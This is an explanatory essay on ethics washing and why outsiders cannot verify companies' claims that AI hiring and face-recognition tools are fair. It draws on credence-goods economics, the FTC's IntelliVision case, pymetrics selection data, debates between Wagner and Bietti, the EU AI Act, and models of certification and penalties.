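# Ethics washing and unverifiable fairness claims about AI

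## Why outsiders cannot check claims that an AI system is fair or ethical

Ethics washing means presenting an organisation as ethical to gain reputation or avoid regulation when its conduct does not match. Critics make this accusation against companies that publish principles for artificial intelligence (AI) or advertise their systems as fair, unbiased or responsibly built. It is usually hard to tell whether a particular company deserves the accusation, because hardly anyone outside the company can test its claims. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s in car repairs, surgery and organic food, which they call credence goods because buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them.

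IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, California, sells face-recognition software that lets people open a home security system by scanning their face. From late 2018 to early 2024, the company claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias". A homeowner whose panel keeps failing to recognise her can't tell from this whether the software fails women more often than men. To find out, somebody has to run it on a great many faces of known sex and origin and count the errors for each group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does this, and IntelliVision submitted its algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Their error rates differed by sex and by region of birth.

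The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, cited those results in its December 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. It also alleged that the company had no testing of its own to support the promise, and that it had trained the software on the faces of about 100,000 people while advertising "millions of faces". IntelliVision settled, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. By then the company had used the slogan for about five years. This was an easy case because a face either matches or it does not, and a government laboratory had the pictures. Claims about hiring software are harder to check, since nobody can know for certain whether a rejected applicant was the right one to hire.

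### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers learn their quality. Clothes are a search good because shoppers can inspect them before paying, while wine is an experience good because buyers learn its quality by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, which is worthwhile only if the appendix is diseased. The patient cannot tell whether it was, even after the operation.

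Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that two lines of research grew out of that paper and use the term for rather different things. One deals with expert services such as car repair, where the mechanic both diagnoses the fault and fixes it. The customer can tell whether the car runs afterwards, but not whether it needed the new part, so the mechanic can do too much, do too little, or bill for work he never did. This happens often. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a Swiss experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some.

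The other line of research deals with what Kerschbamer calls label credence goods, such as organic vegetables or dolphin-safe tuna. Buyers of these goods know exactly what they want without needing a diagnosis, but they cannot tell whether they got it, either when they buy the product or after they eat it.

Claims that an AI system is fair are mostly of this label type, because they usually describe a hidden property of a finished product. An employer may know that it wants screening software that does not put Black applicants at a disadvantage, but using the software for a year will not by itself reveal whether it meets that requirement. There is some overlap with expert services, since a consultant who finds bias in a client's system and then charges for removing it is in much the same position as the mechanic.

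The difference matters because remedies for dishonest mechanics do not work as well for label credence goods. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people trade as buyers and sellers in a laboratory market. Obliging sellers to solve the buyer's problem had a crucial effect on how well the market worked, while letting buyers verify what they had received had at best a minor effect. But such an obligation only works if somebody can tell whether the seller has succeeded, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that success is almost by definition unobservable for label credence goods. Second opinions have no obvious counterpart either, because a second mechanic can inspect the car, but a second fishmonger looking at the same tuna learns nothing about the net that caught it.

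### What an applicant can see and what only the vendor can

In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) distinguish credence attributes from Potemkin attributes. Outsiders can establish a credence attribute only by repeated observation or at great cost, a narrower definition of "credence" than Darby and Karni's. Bias is their leading example. Potemkin attributes, such as whether the developers followed their ethics principles or how thoroughly they tested the system before release, cannot be established at all without inside information.

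Bias is a credence attribute because it is a pattern across people, and each person sees only their own case. Fortune (2025) reported that Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday, alleging that its algorithms discriminated against him by race, age and disability and led employers to reject him over a hundred times in seven years. Workday denies it. Mobley has far more rejections to point to than most applicants would, but they don't show how the same software treated younger applicants with the same record.

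*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data that no applicant has. The data came from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games, and covered 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. The average person applied 1.24 times, so most applicants saw only one result. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an outsider would need the outcomes of roughly 1,150 applicants from each group.

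An outsider who had the outcome figures would also need to sort them by job. Under a US rule of thumb, regulators become concerned when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The pymetrics figures meet that standard when all jobs are pooled, but in 10.62% of positions the rate for Black applicants fell below it, by margins too large to attribute to chance. Pooling can hide such gaps when a tool favours a group in one sort of job and disfavours it in another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance. A "bias-free" claim can therefore look true or false depending on how the same records are grouped, even when each table is accurate.

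Claims about process are even harder to check. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that "we proactively debias each of our algorithms". Hiring outcomes cannot confirm or refute this, because equal selection rates might be luck and unequal ones might remain after a sincere attempt to debias. Checking the claim requires access to the company's models and training process, which outside researchers once had in a study that pymetrics paid for. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Seven is a small sample of the models in use, but the finding makes the claim fairly believable. It also makes the claim less reassuring, because the company's records later showed adverse impact for one position in ten.

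Vendors may come to prefer wording that is harder to test. The World Economic Forum's company profile *Pymetrics* credits the firm with the only predictive hiring technology "to ensure that algorithms are bias-free". Someone with the data could disprove that claim. Harver's sales page for the same product, *pymetrics for Game-Based Assessments*, instead advertises "bias-reducing games" without saying what their bias is compared with. Workday responded to publicity about the lawsuit with two outside accreditations of a clear Potemkin attribute, its "commitment to developing AI responsibly and transparently".

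### "Fair" may not mean one thing

Even with every record and access to the inside of the software, an outsider might be unable to say whether the claim was true, because people can define "fair" or "ethical" in incompatible ways.

If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, a tool that makes no mistakes selects 60 men and 40 women. The tool is fair when judged by error rates, which are zero for both groups, but unfair when judged by selection rates, because it selects women at two-thirds the rate of men. An employer that insisted on equal selection rates and took 50 of each would have to reject at least 10 qualified men and accept at least 10 unqualified women, so the error rates would no longer match.

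An imperfect tool has the same problem. Suppose it selects a share *t* of qualified applicants and a share *f* of unqualified ones, the same for both sexes, so that its error rates are equal. It then selects 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of the men and 0.4*t* + 0.6*f* of the women. The difference is 0.2(*t* − *f*), which is zero only when *t* equals *f*, meaning that the tool is no better than a lottery at picking qualified people. No useful tool can satisfy both definitions as long as the two groups differ in the share who are qualified.

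The example also takes the standard for "qualified" as given. The pymetrics models learn that standard from at least 50 people already doing the job. If past hiring was skewed, the standard may be too, and a zero error rate measured against it would be weak evidence of fairness.

Andrew Ferguson was one of the FTC's five commissioners when it brought the IntelliVision case. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he declined to rule that an unbiased system must have equal error rates. He wrote that other definitions might depend on what the developers intended, how hard they worked to avoid artificial disparities, or whether a disparity reflects something real. He still voted against the company. IntelliVision had not specified what it meant by "bias", so in his view it had to be able to support every interpretation that a reasonable customer might adopt.

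That is a sensible rule for advertising, and it holds whoever chose to make a vague claim responsible for the vagueness. But an outsider can't use it to determine which definition of fairness is right. Two of Ferguson's alternatives, intention and diligence, would make fairness claims harder for her to check, because fairness would then depend on facts only insiders know rather than on something she could estimate with enough data.

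### Why the untested tool sells

Vendors have less reason to build a good tool if buyers cannot tell it from a poor one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a screening tool tested and corrected for bias costs a vendor 50 to build and is worth 100 to a buyer, while an untested tool costs 30 and is worth 70. Testing is the better choice overall because it adds 30 of value for 20 of cost.

Now suppose half the vendors test and all of them claim to. Buyers know the proportions but not which vendors test, so they pay the average value, 85. Honest vendors earn 35 on each sale and the others earn 55. More generally, if a share *q* of vendors test, buyers pay 70 + 30*q*, a vendor who tests earns 20 + 30*q*, and one who does not earns 40 + 30*q*. The gap is always 20, the cost of the testing, so honest vendors have a reason to stop testing however many of them there are. Once they have all stopped,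 the price is 70. Each sale then yields a surplus (value to the buyer minus cost of building) of 40, instead of the 50 it would have yielded if everyone had tested. Vendors also earn 40 a sale, instead of the 50 they would earn if all of them tested and buyers could believe it.

A wine seller who overstated quality would probably soon lose customers, because a buyer who gets a bad bottle goes elsewhere next time. Buyers of a credence good cannot judge its quality even after using it, so reputation does little to deter false claims. Having some honest vendors may not solve this problem. In *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, Streb and Torrens (2012) built a model that includes people who will not say what they do not mean, and found that their presence is not enough to make trade more likely unless a further condition of traceability holds.

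Besides staying silent, vendors of poor tools may be able to obscure how their products compare with better ones. *Contesting fake news* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2025) models two firms whose published information jointly determines how accurately a label ranks their products. When consumers differ little in how much they care about quality, both firms help to make the label more accurate. When consumers differ a lot, the weaker firm does better by spending money to make it less accurate. The model is abstract and is not about hiring, but a word with several defensible definitions, such as "fair", would seem to help a firm in that position.

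The example is simpler than any real market. Some large buyers run their own tests, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a vendor that publishes false claims, as it did against IntelliVision. The example's most doubtful assumption is that the tested tool is worth 30 more to the buyer.

### The employer buys and the applicant bears the harm

Tuna buyers who care about dolphins pay for something they themselves want, but employers pay for hiring software, and the applicants whom a biased tool screens out have no part in the sale. Suppose that of the 30 in value that testing adds, 5 goes to the employer, through better hires and fewer legal worries, and 25 goes to applicants. An employer who could see the tool's quality would then pay 75 for a tested tool and 70 for an untested one. Because testing costs 20, no vendor would do it, even without any deception. In this example, better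 information restores testing only if the employer's own share of the benefit is above 20.

Some employers seem to have little interest in their applicants' demographics. At pymetrics, the client decided whether the vendor could ask applicants for their race or sex, and race is missing for about 60% of the applicants whom Bommasani and colleagues studied. Some of those employers may have collected the information themselves at an earlier stage, so the figure may overstate how often it was unavailable to them. Applicants have no contract with the vendor and can see little of what it does. Rumage (2026) describes a proposed class action against Eightfold, another hiring platform, in which the plaintiffs allege that it scores people on data they cannot see, correct or dispute.

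Lawsuits can make companies bear part of the applicant's loss. A vendor executive told DeRose (2026) that the cases against Workday and Eightfold had led the vendor's lawyers to give its product teams "a lot more oversight". But vendors can easily pass responsibility to their customers. Workday responded publicly to Mobley's suit by saying that its tools make no hiring decisions and that its customers keep "full control".

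Those customers could ask for more. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, advises employers to require vendors by contract to report selection rates for each position and demographic group. "Everything feels quite voluntary right now," she said in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. But employers have some reason not to ask, because they might end up holding data that a rejected applicant's lawyer would want to see.

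## Whether corporate AI ethics serves to avoid regulation

If neither vendors nor employers have much reason to test hiring tools for bias, a legislature could require them to. Wagner (2018) argues in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that talk of ethics helps to delay such laws, and he calls ethics the new "industry self-regulation". He blames governments as well as companies, because policymakers agree that they must do something about new technologies but struggle to work out what, so they turn to ethics as an easy option that looks like a policy.

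Wagner borrowed the labels now used for this argument. He credits "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. He takes "ethics shopping", the practice of choosing whichever ethical framework is least constraining, from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the main ethics body of the European Union (EU).

### Ethics in place of law

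Wagner's corporate example is Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory that had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. At a conference panel, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved and attributed the data sharing to the British government. One panelist's remarks are weak evidence of a company's motives, but they show how ethics can substitute for law, because the speaker treated the company's ethics as separate from its legal problem.

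Wagner's argument is stronger where he turns to the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2018 the Commission announced that it would draft AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which was already law. Wagner asks why, if the Commission wanted AI developers to respect the Charter, it didn't simply call for its implementation. Restating rights as ethical guidance weakens them, because nobody can go to court over a guideline. He calls the result "potential fundamental rights". The Commission did threaten stricter regulation, but it did not specify what would trigger a law or what the law would contain. Wagner expected that companies would have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before the Commission acted, which would, absurdly, give anyone who wanted these rights to become enforceable a reason to violate those rights.

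People who rewrite rights as ethical principles can also choose which rights to keep. The European Commission planned to build on the principles of the European Group on Ethics, which included human dignity and added sustainability but left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights.

None of this requires anyone to be dishonest. An ethics team can be entirely sincere and still give a minister a reason to wait.

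Wagner thinks that law and ethics can work side by side, especially in the design of technology, and he sets six minimum criteria that separate "thick" approaches from "thin" ones. The criteria differ a good deal in how easily an outsider could check them. The table lists them from easiest to hardest, though Wagner does not rank them this way himself.

| Wagner's criterion | Can an outsider check it? |
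|---|---|
| A clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict | Yes, by reading it |
| A stable list of standards, with plausible reasons for choosing some values over others | Yes, by comparing the list with older copies and judging the reasons |
| Early and regular engagement with all relevant stakeholders | Partly. Affected groups know whether the company consulted them, but not whether it had already decided |
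| A mechanism for independent external oversight | Partly. Outsiders can see that it exists, but not what the company shows the overseers |
| Transparent procedures on why the company took its decisions | Partly. Outsiders can read the reasons, but cannot tell whether they were the real ones |
| Ethics does not substitute for fundamental or human rights | Hardly. The answer depends on what the company would have done, or lobbied for, without its ethics programme |

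The two criteria that are easiest to meet concern documents, which a company can produce with little effort. The hardest bears most directly on Wagner's charge that companies use ethics to avoid regulation, because a company could meet the other five and still be doing that.

### A council that lasted nine days

Google's AI advisory council soon provided a test of these criteria. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the council on 26 March. It was meant to complement Google's internal processes for applying the AI principles the company had published the previous June. According to Time, Google asked eight members to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias. Within a week, one had declined, and Google staff were petitioning against another, Kay Coles James, because of her record on LGBT rights.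 Google closed the council on 4 April, saying it could not function as the company had wanted "in the current environment".

Google's council included outsiders, which is more than many ethics programmes do. But it fell well short of independent oversight, because its job was to advise and Google alone decided whether it would continue.

Bryson (2019), a member of the group, saw more value in it. She described its members as people who knew things Google did not, were likely to say exactly what they thought, and would also listen and change their minds. Such people might have talked Google out of some bad decisions, but they would have had no power to block any.

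### Bietti's defence of ethics

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti agrees with much of the case against corporate ethics. But in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she argues that some critics conclude from companies' abuse of ethics that ethics itself is worthless, which she calls ethics bashing. She traces it to three misunderstandings. These critics take ethics to be a communications strategy that covers up bad behaviour, treat philosophy as a rival to political representation and organising, and dismiss it as ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical solutions.

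Bietti's revised version of the paper, published in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special journal issue edited by Ben Green, names some of the critics. Paul Nemitz had asked which challenges of AI could safely be left to ethics and which needed enforceable, democratic rules. Philip Alston, a human rights expert, had joked that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti answers that law and ethics cannot be separated so neatly, because people make moral choices whenever they write, interpret or apply a law. Even the demand that law replace corporate ethics rests on a moral argument about what companies owe to the people they affect. Nemitz could reply that he needs no moral theory to prefer a rule that a court can enforce, and for many practical purposes he would be right.

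Bietti's positive case for ethics depends on distinguishing its instrumental value from its intrinsic value. Ethics has instrumental value when it brings about something else, such as a safer product or a better reputation, and intrinsic value when people reason about right and wrong because they want to get the answer right. In her view, the more people pursue ethics for outside purposes, the less it is worth morally. Properly done, ethics is a form of inquiry that people can use to judge any way of governing technology, including self-regulation and statute.

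She then applies this inquiry to corporate ethics, and is about as harsh as Wagner. Her first argument is that in-house ethics does society little good because the company sets its limits. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not because of its ethics staff. She finds similar limits in the European Commission's expert group on AI, where the researchers Linnet Taylor and Lina Dencik recorded a long discussion about which uses of AI to rule out. Corporate participants eventually insisted that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document". This supports Wagner's charge better than his own DeepMind anecdote does, because it shows companies weakening a particular text.

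Bietti also argues that moral reasoning loses its intrinsic value when it is not allowed to question what the employer wants. A company philosopher might be free to ask whether a face-recognition system works as well on black faces as on white ones, but not whether the police should have it at all. Even useful ethics work can mislead the public into thinking a disputed practice has become acceptable. Facebook's Oversight Board rules on which posts may stay up, and in her view this draws attention away from the algorithms that choose what users see.

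Bietti asks whether a board's decisions can constrain Google's pursuit of profit. By this argument, the dispute over who sat on Google's council seems secondary, because choosing eight better advisers would not have changed whether the council could constrain the company.

### What is left of ethics without the misuse

Wagner and Bietti both reject ethics as a substitute for law, but they differ on what role it should have when companies aren't misusing it. Wagner sees it mainly as a discipline for designing technology and holds that ethics must never displace fundamental rights. Bietti also sees it as the way people work out what their rights and laws should be.

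For example, a hiring tool usually cannot deliver both equal selection rates and equal error rates, so a legislature has to choose which to require. Wagner's criteria call for plausible reasons for that choice but don't establish which reasons are good, so Bietti's argument is stronger on this point.

Bietti has a harder time explaining how an outsider would recognise genuine ethical inquiry. Only the philosopher knows whether she is reasoning for the sake of the truth or for her salary, so outsiders cannot verify her motive. Bietti recognises this problem and shifts from intentions to scope, asking whether the philosopher may question what her employer requires. This test is more useful because outsiders can ask about publication rights and notice who loses a job. Bietti's example is Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher whom, in Bietti's account, Google fired in December 2020 after a dispute over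 publishing a paper.

Green (2021) thinks the important dispute is over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it, not whether ethics is desirable. He finds tech ethics vague, toothless and too focused on the individual engineer. Elsewhere in the same journal issue, he argues for openly embracing politics instead of ethics. Bietti cites that work as an example of separating the two too sharply, since she thinks an ethics that ignores inequality is empty. Both want to discuss corporate power, so their disagreement is partly over terminology. It still matters in practice, because if the question of which applicants a tool may disadvantage is political, hiring better philosophers will not settle it, and the applicants need some say in the answer.

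Writing ethics as a list of principles makes it easier to leave the politics out. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who worked on a US commission on human-subjects research in the 1970s, found that its members could usually agree on what to do in a specific case and began to differ only when they turned to principles. With AI, the pattern has been nearly the opposite. Companies readily endorse fairness in general, but disagreement starts when somebody has to decide who gains from a particular tool and who is harmed by its errors.

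### The EU did pass a law

Wagner came close to predicting that the EU's AI ethics would stay non-binding until enough violations had come to light. The EU has since passed a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight practices that have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It also lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, which brings further duties.

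Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to two European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management.

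If Wagner's charge is that ethics takes the place of law, events in the EU count against it. The guidelines may still have delayed the law, but nobody knows when the Commission would have acted without them. The recent postponement gives Wagner little support, since the missing standards had little to do with ethics guidelines. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that Brussels has merely gained time, but she thinks the Act is too strict on high-risk systems, which is nearly the opposite of Wagner's complaint.

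Job applicants in the EU are still in something like the position he described. Until December 2027 they must rely on older laws, which the European Commission considers insufficient for the problems AI raises. By then they will have waited about nine years since the Commission announced its guidelines.

### Broken promises and promises nobody can check

Published principles might restrain a company even without a law. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) looked for signs of this in what OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, writes about its work. They collected 424 articles published on the company's website between December 2015 and July 2025, and 30 research publications that mentioned ethics. They used software to count words for 75 concepts by year, then read the texts containing "ethics" or a variant to see how OpenAI used the word.

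Only 16 of OpenAI's web articles, or 3.8%, contained the word "ethics". Its use peaked in 2024 at seven mentions, compared with 687 of "safe" or "safety" and 386 of "risk". The article that used it most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose old job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in the company's research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 checked. Two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors.

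Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant ethics washing. That goes further than their evidence, because washing requires a gap between words and conduct, and they measured only words. A company that stops using the word "ethics" might still test for bias just as carefully under the name of "safety", or it might have stopped testing. It's also unclear whether the finding is evidence for washing or against it, since a company that wanted to pass for ethical would presumably use the word more than seven times a year. Word counts can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. Mentions of "policy" peaked in 2017, but the word then mostly meant the rule by which a learning program chooses its actions, which the researchers caught by looking at the surrounding phrases. They leave comparing OpenAI's statements with its practice to future research.

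Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring what companies do. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company lets outsiders probe its models for dangerous behaviour, and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

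The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks on the three items.)

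The scores do not show how many promises the companies kept. A zero means that the search did not find sufficient public evidence, and for most of the commitments the companies had never promised to publish any. A company that protects its model weights well also has good reason not to disclose how. Fourteen companies got full points for marking audio and images as AI-generated, many of them because they make neither. One commitment has "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination" in its title, but its four items cover trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. The scores therefore provide almost no information about whether the companies' systems are fair.

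To show that a company broke a promise, a critic needs a promise specific enough to be broken and evidence that the company broke it. The commitment on public reporting comes closest to meeting both conditions. Companies promised to report the limitations of their new models, so a missing report is evidence of a breach, provided that the model fell under the commitment and the search was thorough. OpenAI did not get the point for this commitment, despite its high total score. The promise to run a programme for detecting insider threats is harder to check. Only Anthropic gave public signs of having such a programme, and outsiders cannot tell whether the other 15 companies have one. The promise to "empower" trust and safety teams is so vague that even someone with full access to a company might be unable to decide whether the company had kept it.

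Critics who call all of these commitments ethics washing claim more than they can show, though companies invite the accusation by making promises that nobody can check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been met, and that companies publish a report on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing. Outsiders could then catch more broken promises, but they would still be relying on the company's own account.

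## Whether certification and penalties can make fairness claims credible

Cihon and colleagues argue that certification would make a company's account of its own conduct easier to believe, because someone independent would have checked it. An assessor examines a product, process, person or organisation against stated criteria, and a certifier, which may be the same body, attests that it meets them. Buyers who cannot inspect the software themselves can then rely on someone who has.

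An assessor can collect the hiring outcomes that no single applicant sees, and can go inside the company to check Potemkin attributes such as how thoroughly it tested its software. Cihon and colleagues expect such assessments to change companies' conduct as well as reveal it, because companies get credit for meeting the criteria and may get caught if they don't.

### Two ways a certificate can fail

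Symbol-substance decoupling occurs when a company is certified as meeting criteria that it does not meet. Cihon and colleagues give ethics washing as their example. Means-ends decoupling occurs when the company does meet the criteria, but this does not produce the result they were meant to secure. Suppose a certificate requires a tool to select Black applicants at no less than 80% of the White rate across all jobs combined. On the figures that Bommasani and colleagues studied, pymetrics could have earned it honestly even though one in ten of its positions fell below that threshold, and applicants for those positions would have gained nothing from the certificate.

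Cihon and colleagues recommend assessing companies continuously to keep certificates accurate, since software changes after an inspection. They also want qualified, independent assessors to gather their own evidence, because a company can mislead an assessor who relies on data the company supplies. They say failing should hurt a company's reputation or sales, but the assessment should not be so burdensome that good companies stay away. Finally, they recommend that companies absorb the values behind the criteria into their identity and strategy. This is less helpful to outsiders, who would have just as much trouble verifying it.

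Means-ends decoupling, in which companies meet the criteria but the criteria fail to achieve their purpose, is harder to fix. Criteria may ignore local circumstances, relieve one problem while worsening another, or be so rigid that companies cannot adopt a better solution. For example, a rule requiring a particular demographically diverse dataset would keep developers from switching to a better one. Cihon and colleagues suggest tailoring the criteria and leaving companies more room for judgement. But more room for judgement makes it harder for an assessor to establish that a company broke a rule.

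Evidence from outside AI suggests that certification can work. Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices, and that companies with those practices tended to perform better environmentally. These are correlations, and some studies found that companies with higher revenues adopt certification more fully, so the results may partly reflect companies that would have done well anyway. Fairness is also harder to assess than emissions. Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021 that methods for verifying it were still being developed.

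### How strict an assessor has to be

In the earlier market example, a tested screening tool cost 50 to build and was worth 100 to the buyer, while an untested one cost 30 and was worth 70. Suppose vendors can apply for a certificate at a cost of 5, and buyers pay 100 for a certified tool and 70 for any other. The assessor always passes tested tools and mistakenly passes untested ones with probability *q*.

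| Vendor | Price | Costs | Average earnings per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and applies | 100 | 50 + 5 | 45 |
| Does not test but applies anyway | 100 if it passes, 70 if it fails | 30 + 5 | 35 + 30*q* |
| Does not test or apply | 70 | 30 | 40 |

An honest vendor earns 45, and a false applicant earns 35 + 30*q, where *q* is the share of untested tools that the assessor passes. The honest vendor therefore earns at least as much as the false applicant only if *q* is at most one third. If the assessor passes half of the untested tools, the false applicant earns 50.

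Raising the price of the certificate does not change the one-third limit, because honest and false applicants both pay it. But a price above 10 can drive out honest applicants, because a vendor who tests would then earn less than 40 and would do better to sell an untested tool without a certificate.

Some vendors may not know how to test, so they will choose between applying falsely and not applying. Applying is better for them once *q* exceeds one sixth. With *q* at a quarter, vendors who can test will prefer to do so, but those who can't can still expect to earn 42.5 from a false application. Some certified tools would then be untested, and buyers who realised this would no longer pay the full 100.

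Penalizing vendors who fail certification helps. If a rejected vendor loses a further 20 per sale, a false applicant earns 15 + 50*q*, and honesty pays for any *q* up to 0.6. But if assessors mistakenly fail one honest vendor in ten, honest vendors earn 40 on average (45 minus a tenth of the 50 that failing takes from them, 30 in lost price and 20 in penalty), no more than they would earn without testing. A heavy penalty therefore needs an assessor who seldom fails good tools.

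All of this assumes that buyers will pay 30 more for a tested tool. If most of the benefit goes to job applicants instead of the employer, nobody will apply for certification, however good the assessor is. Cihon and colleagues accept that voluntary programmes depend on demand. They report that mandatory programmes have higher compliance, though voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective.

### Whether people look behind the label

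The buyers in the example pay for a certificate because it is informative, but people in experiments have rewarded labels without any way of knowing whether the labels were informative.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some also saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant. Among 128 participants, the label raised belief in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to use it by 1.10. A second experiment, with 232 participants, added a version of the label that listed seven EU guidelines for trustworthy AI. This version raised belief in the system's competence by 0.55 points more than the plain label did, although participants had no more evidence that the system followed the guidelines.

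The first two experiments recruited people through social media and direct messages. The third used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population in age, sex and ethnicity, and the effects were smaller. Willingness to use the system averaged 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it, and the label's effect did not differ significantly between important decisions, such as job applications, and music recommendations. People who saw a labelled system also rated a different, unlabelled one 0.29 points lower for competence than people who had seen no label.

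The researchers did not vary the assessment behind the label in any of these experiments. The results therefore cannot show whether participants would have noticed a worthless assessment, but they show that a logo and a few sentences are enough to raise trust.

People pay attention to what a label says. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 participants imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with labels grading the products' data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Trust rose with the grade. Participants trusted products without a label about as much as those graded intermediate, so a vendor expecting a low grade would do better without a label.

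Consumers seem to care less about who issues a certificate. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 people in Britain to rate their approval of different AI certifiers from 1 to 7. Government scored 4.79, non-profit organisations 4.47, commercial third parties 4.19 and companies certifying themselves 4.17. Participants approved significantly more of government than of either commercial option, but hardly distinguished between an outside firm and the company itself. They had read that every certifier would apply the same international standards, which may have made the choice of certifier seem less important. They were also rating certifiers rather than deciding whether to use a certified product.

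In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier experiment that found no evidence that labels increased trust in AI. In their own interviews with 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, the credibility of the labelling authority was one of the main influences on trust. Professional buyers may also consider who issued a certificate. If they don't, a lenient assessor's certificate will be as useful to a vendor as a strict one's, and a vendor who can choose its assessor will have a reason to prefer the lenient one.

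### What HireVue's auditors examined

HireVue, an American company whose software assesses job applicants through video interviews and games, hired an outside auditor, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the auditor had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias.

Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit report and objected in Fast Company that it did not support such a broad conclusion. The auditor had examined only one use of the product, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and not the uses that critics had attacked most, such as analysing applicants' faces. HireVue could fairly answer that it had dropped facial analysis, as it announced at the same time.

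The HireVue audit may have been accurate about what it covered. If Engler is right, the problem arose afterwards, when HireVue used a finding about one use to promote its assessments in general. A stricter auditor would not have prevented this, but a rule requiring companies to state an audit's scope wherever they advertise its result might have, and it would cost very little.

### What a false claim costs the company

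Penalties can deter false claims even without certificates. In the market example, if buyers believe every vendor who claims to have tested, all tools sell for 100. Honest vendors then earn 50 per sale and vendors who falsely claim to have tested earn 70, so the expected penalty must be at least 20 per sale to deter false claims. If the authorities catch 5% of false claims, the fine must be at least 400, since 5% of 400 is 20. If they catch 1%, it must be at least 2,000. These fines are per sale, so a vendor who sold a thousand tools on a false claim would have to pay 400,000 even at the 5% detection rate.

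Angry customers could supply some of the penalty, but an experiment on claims about using AI gives reason to doubt this. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, told 401 Americans about a fictional health insurer that said either that it used AI or that it did not, and then revealed the truth. Participants judged the insurer more harshly for falsely denying that it used AI than for truthfully saying it did not. When the insurer said it used AI, whether the claim was true made no difference to their judgements. The experiment did not test claims about ethics or fairness, and people may well mind a false promise of equal treatment more than a false claim to use AI.

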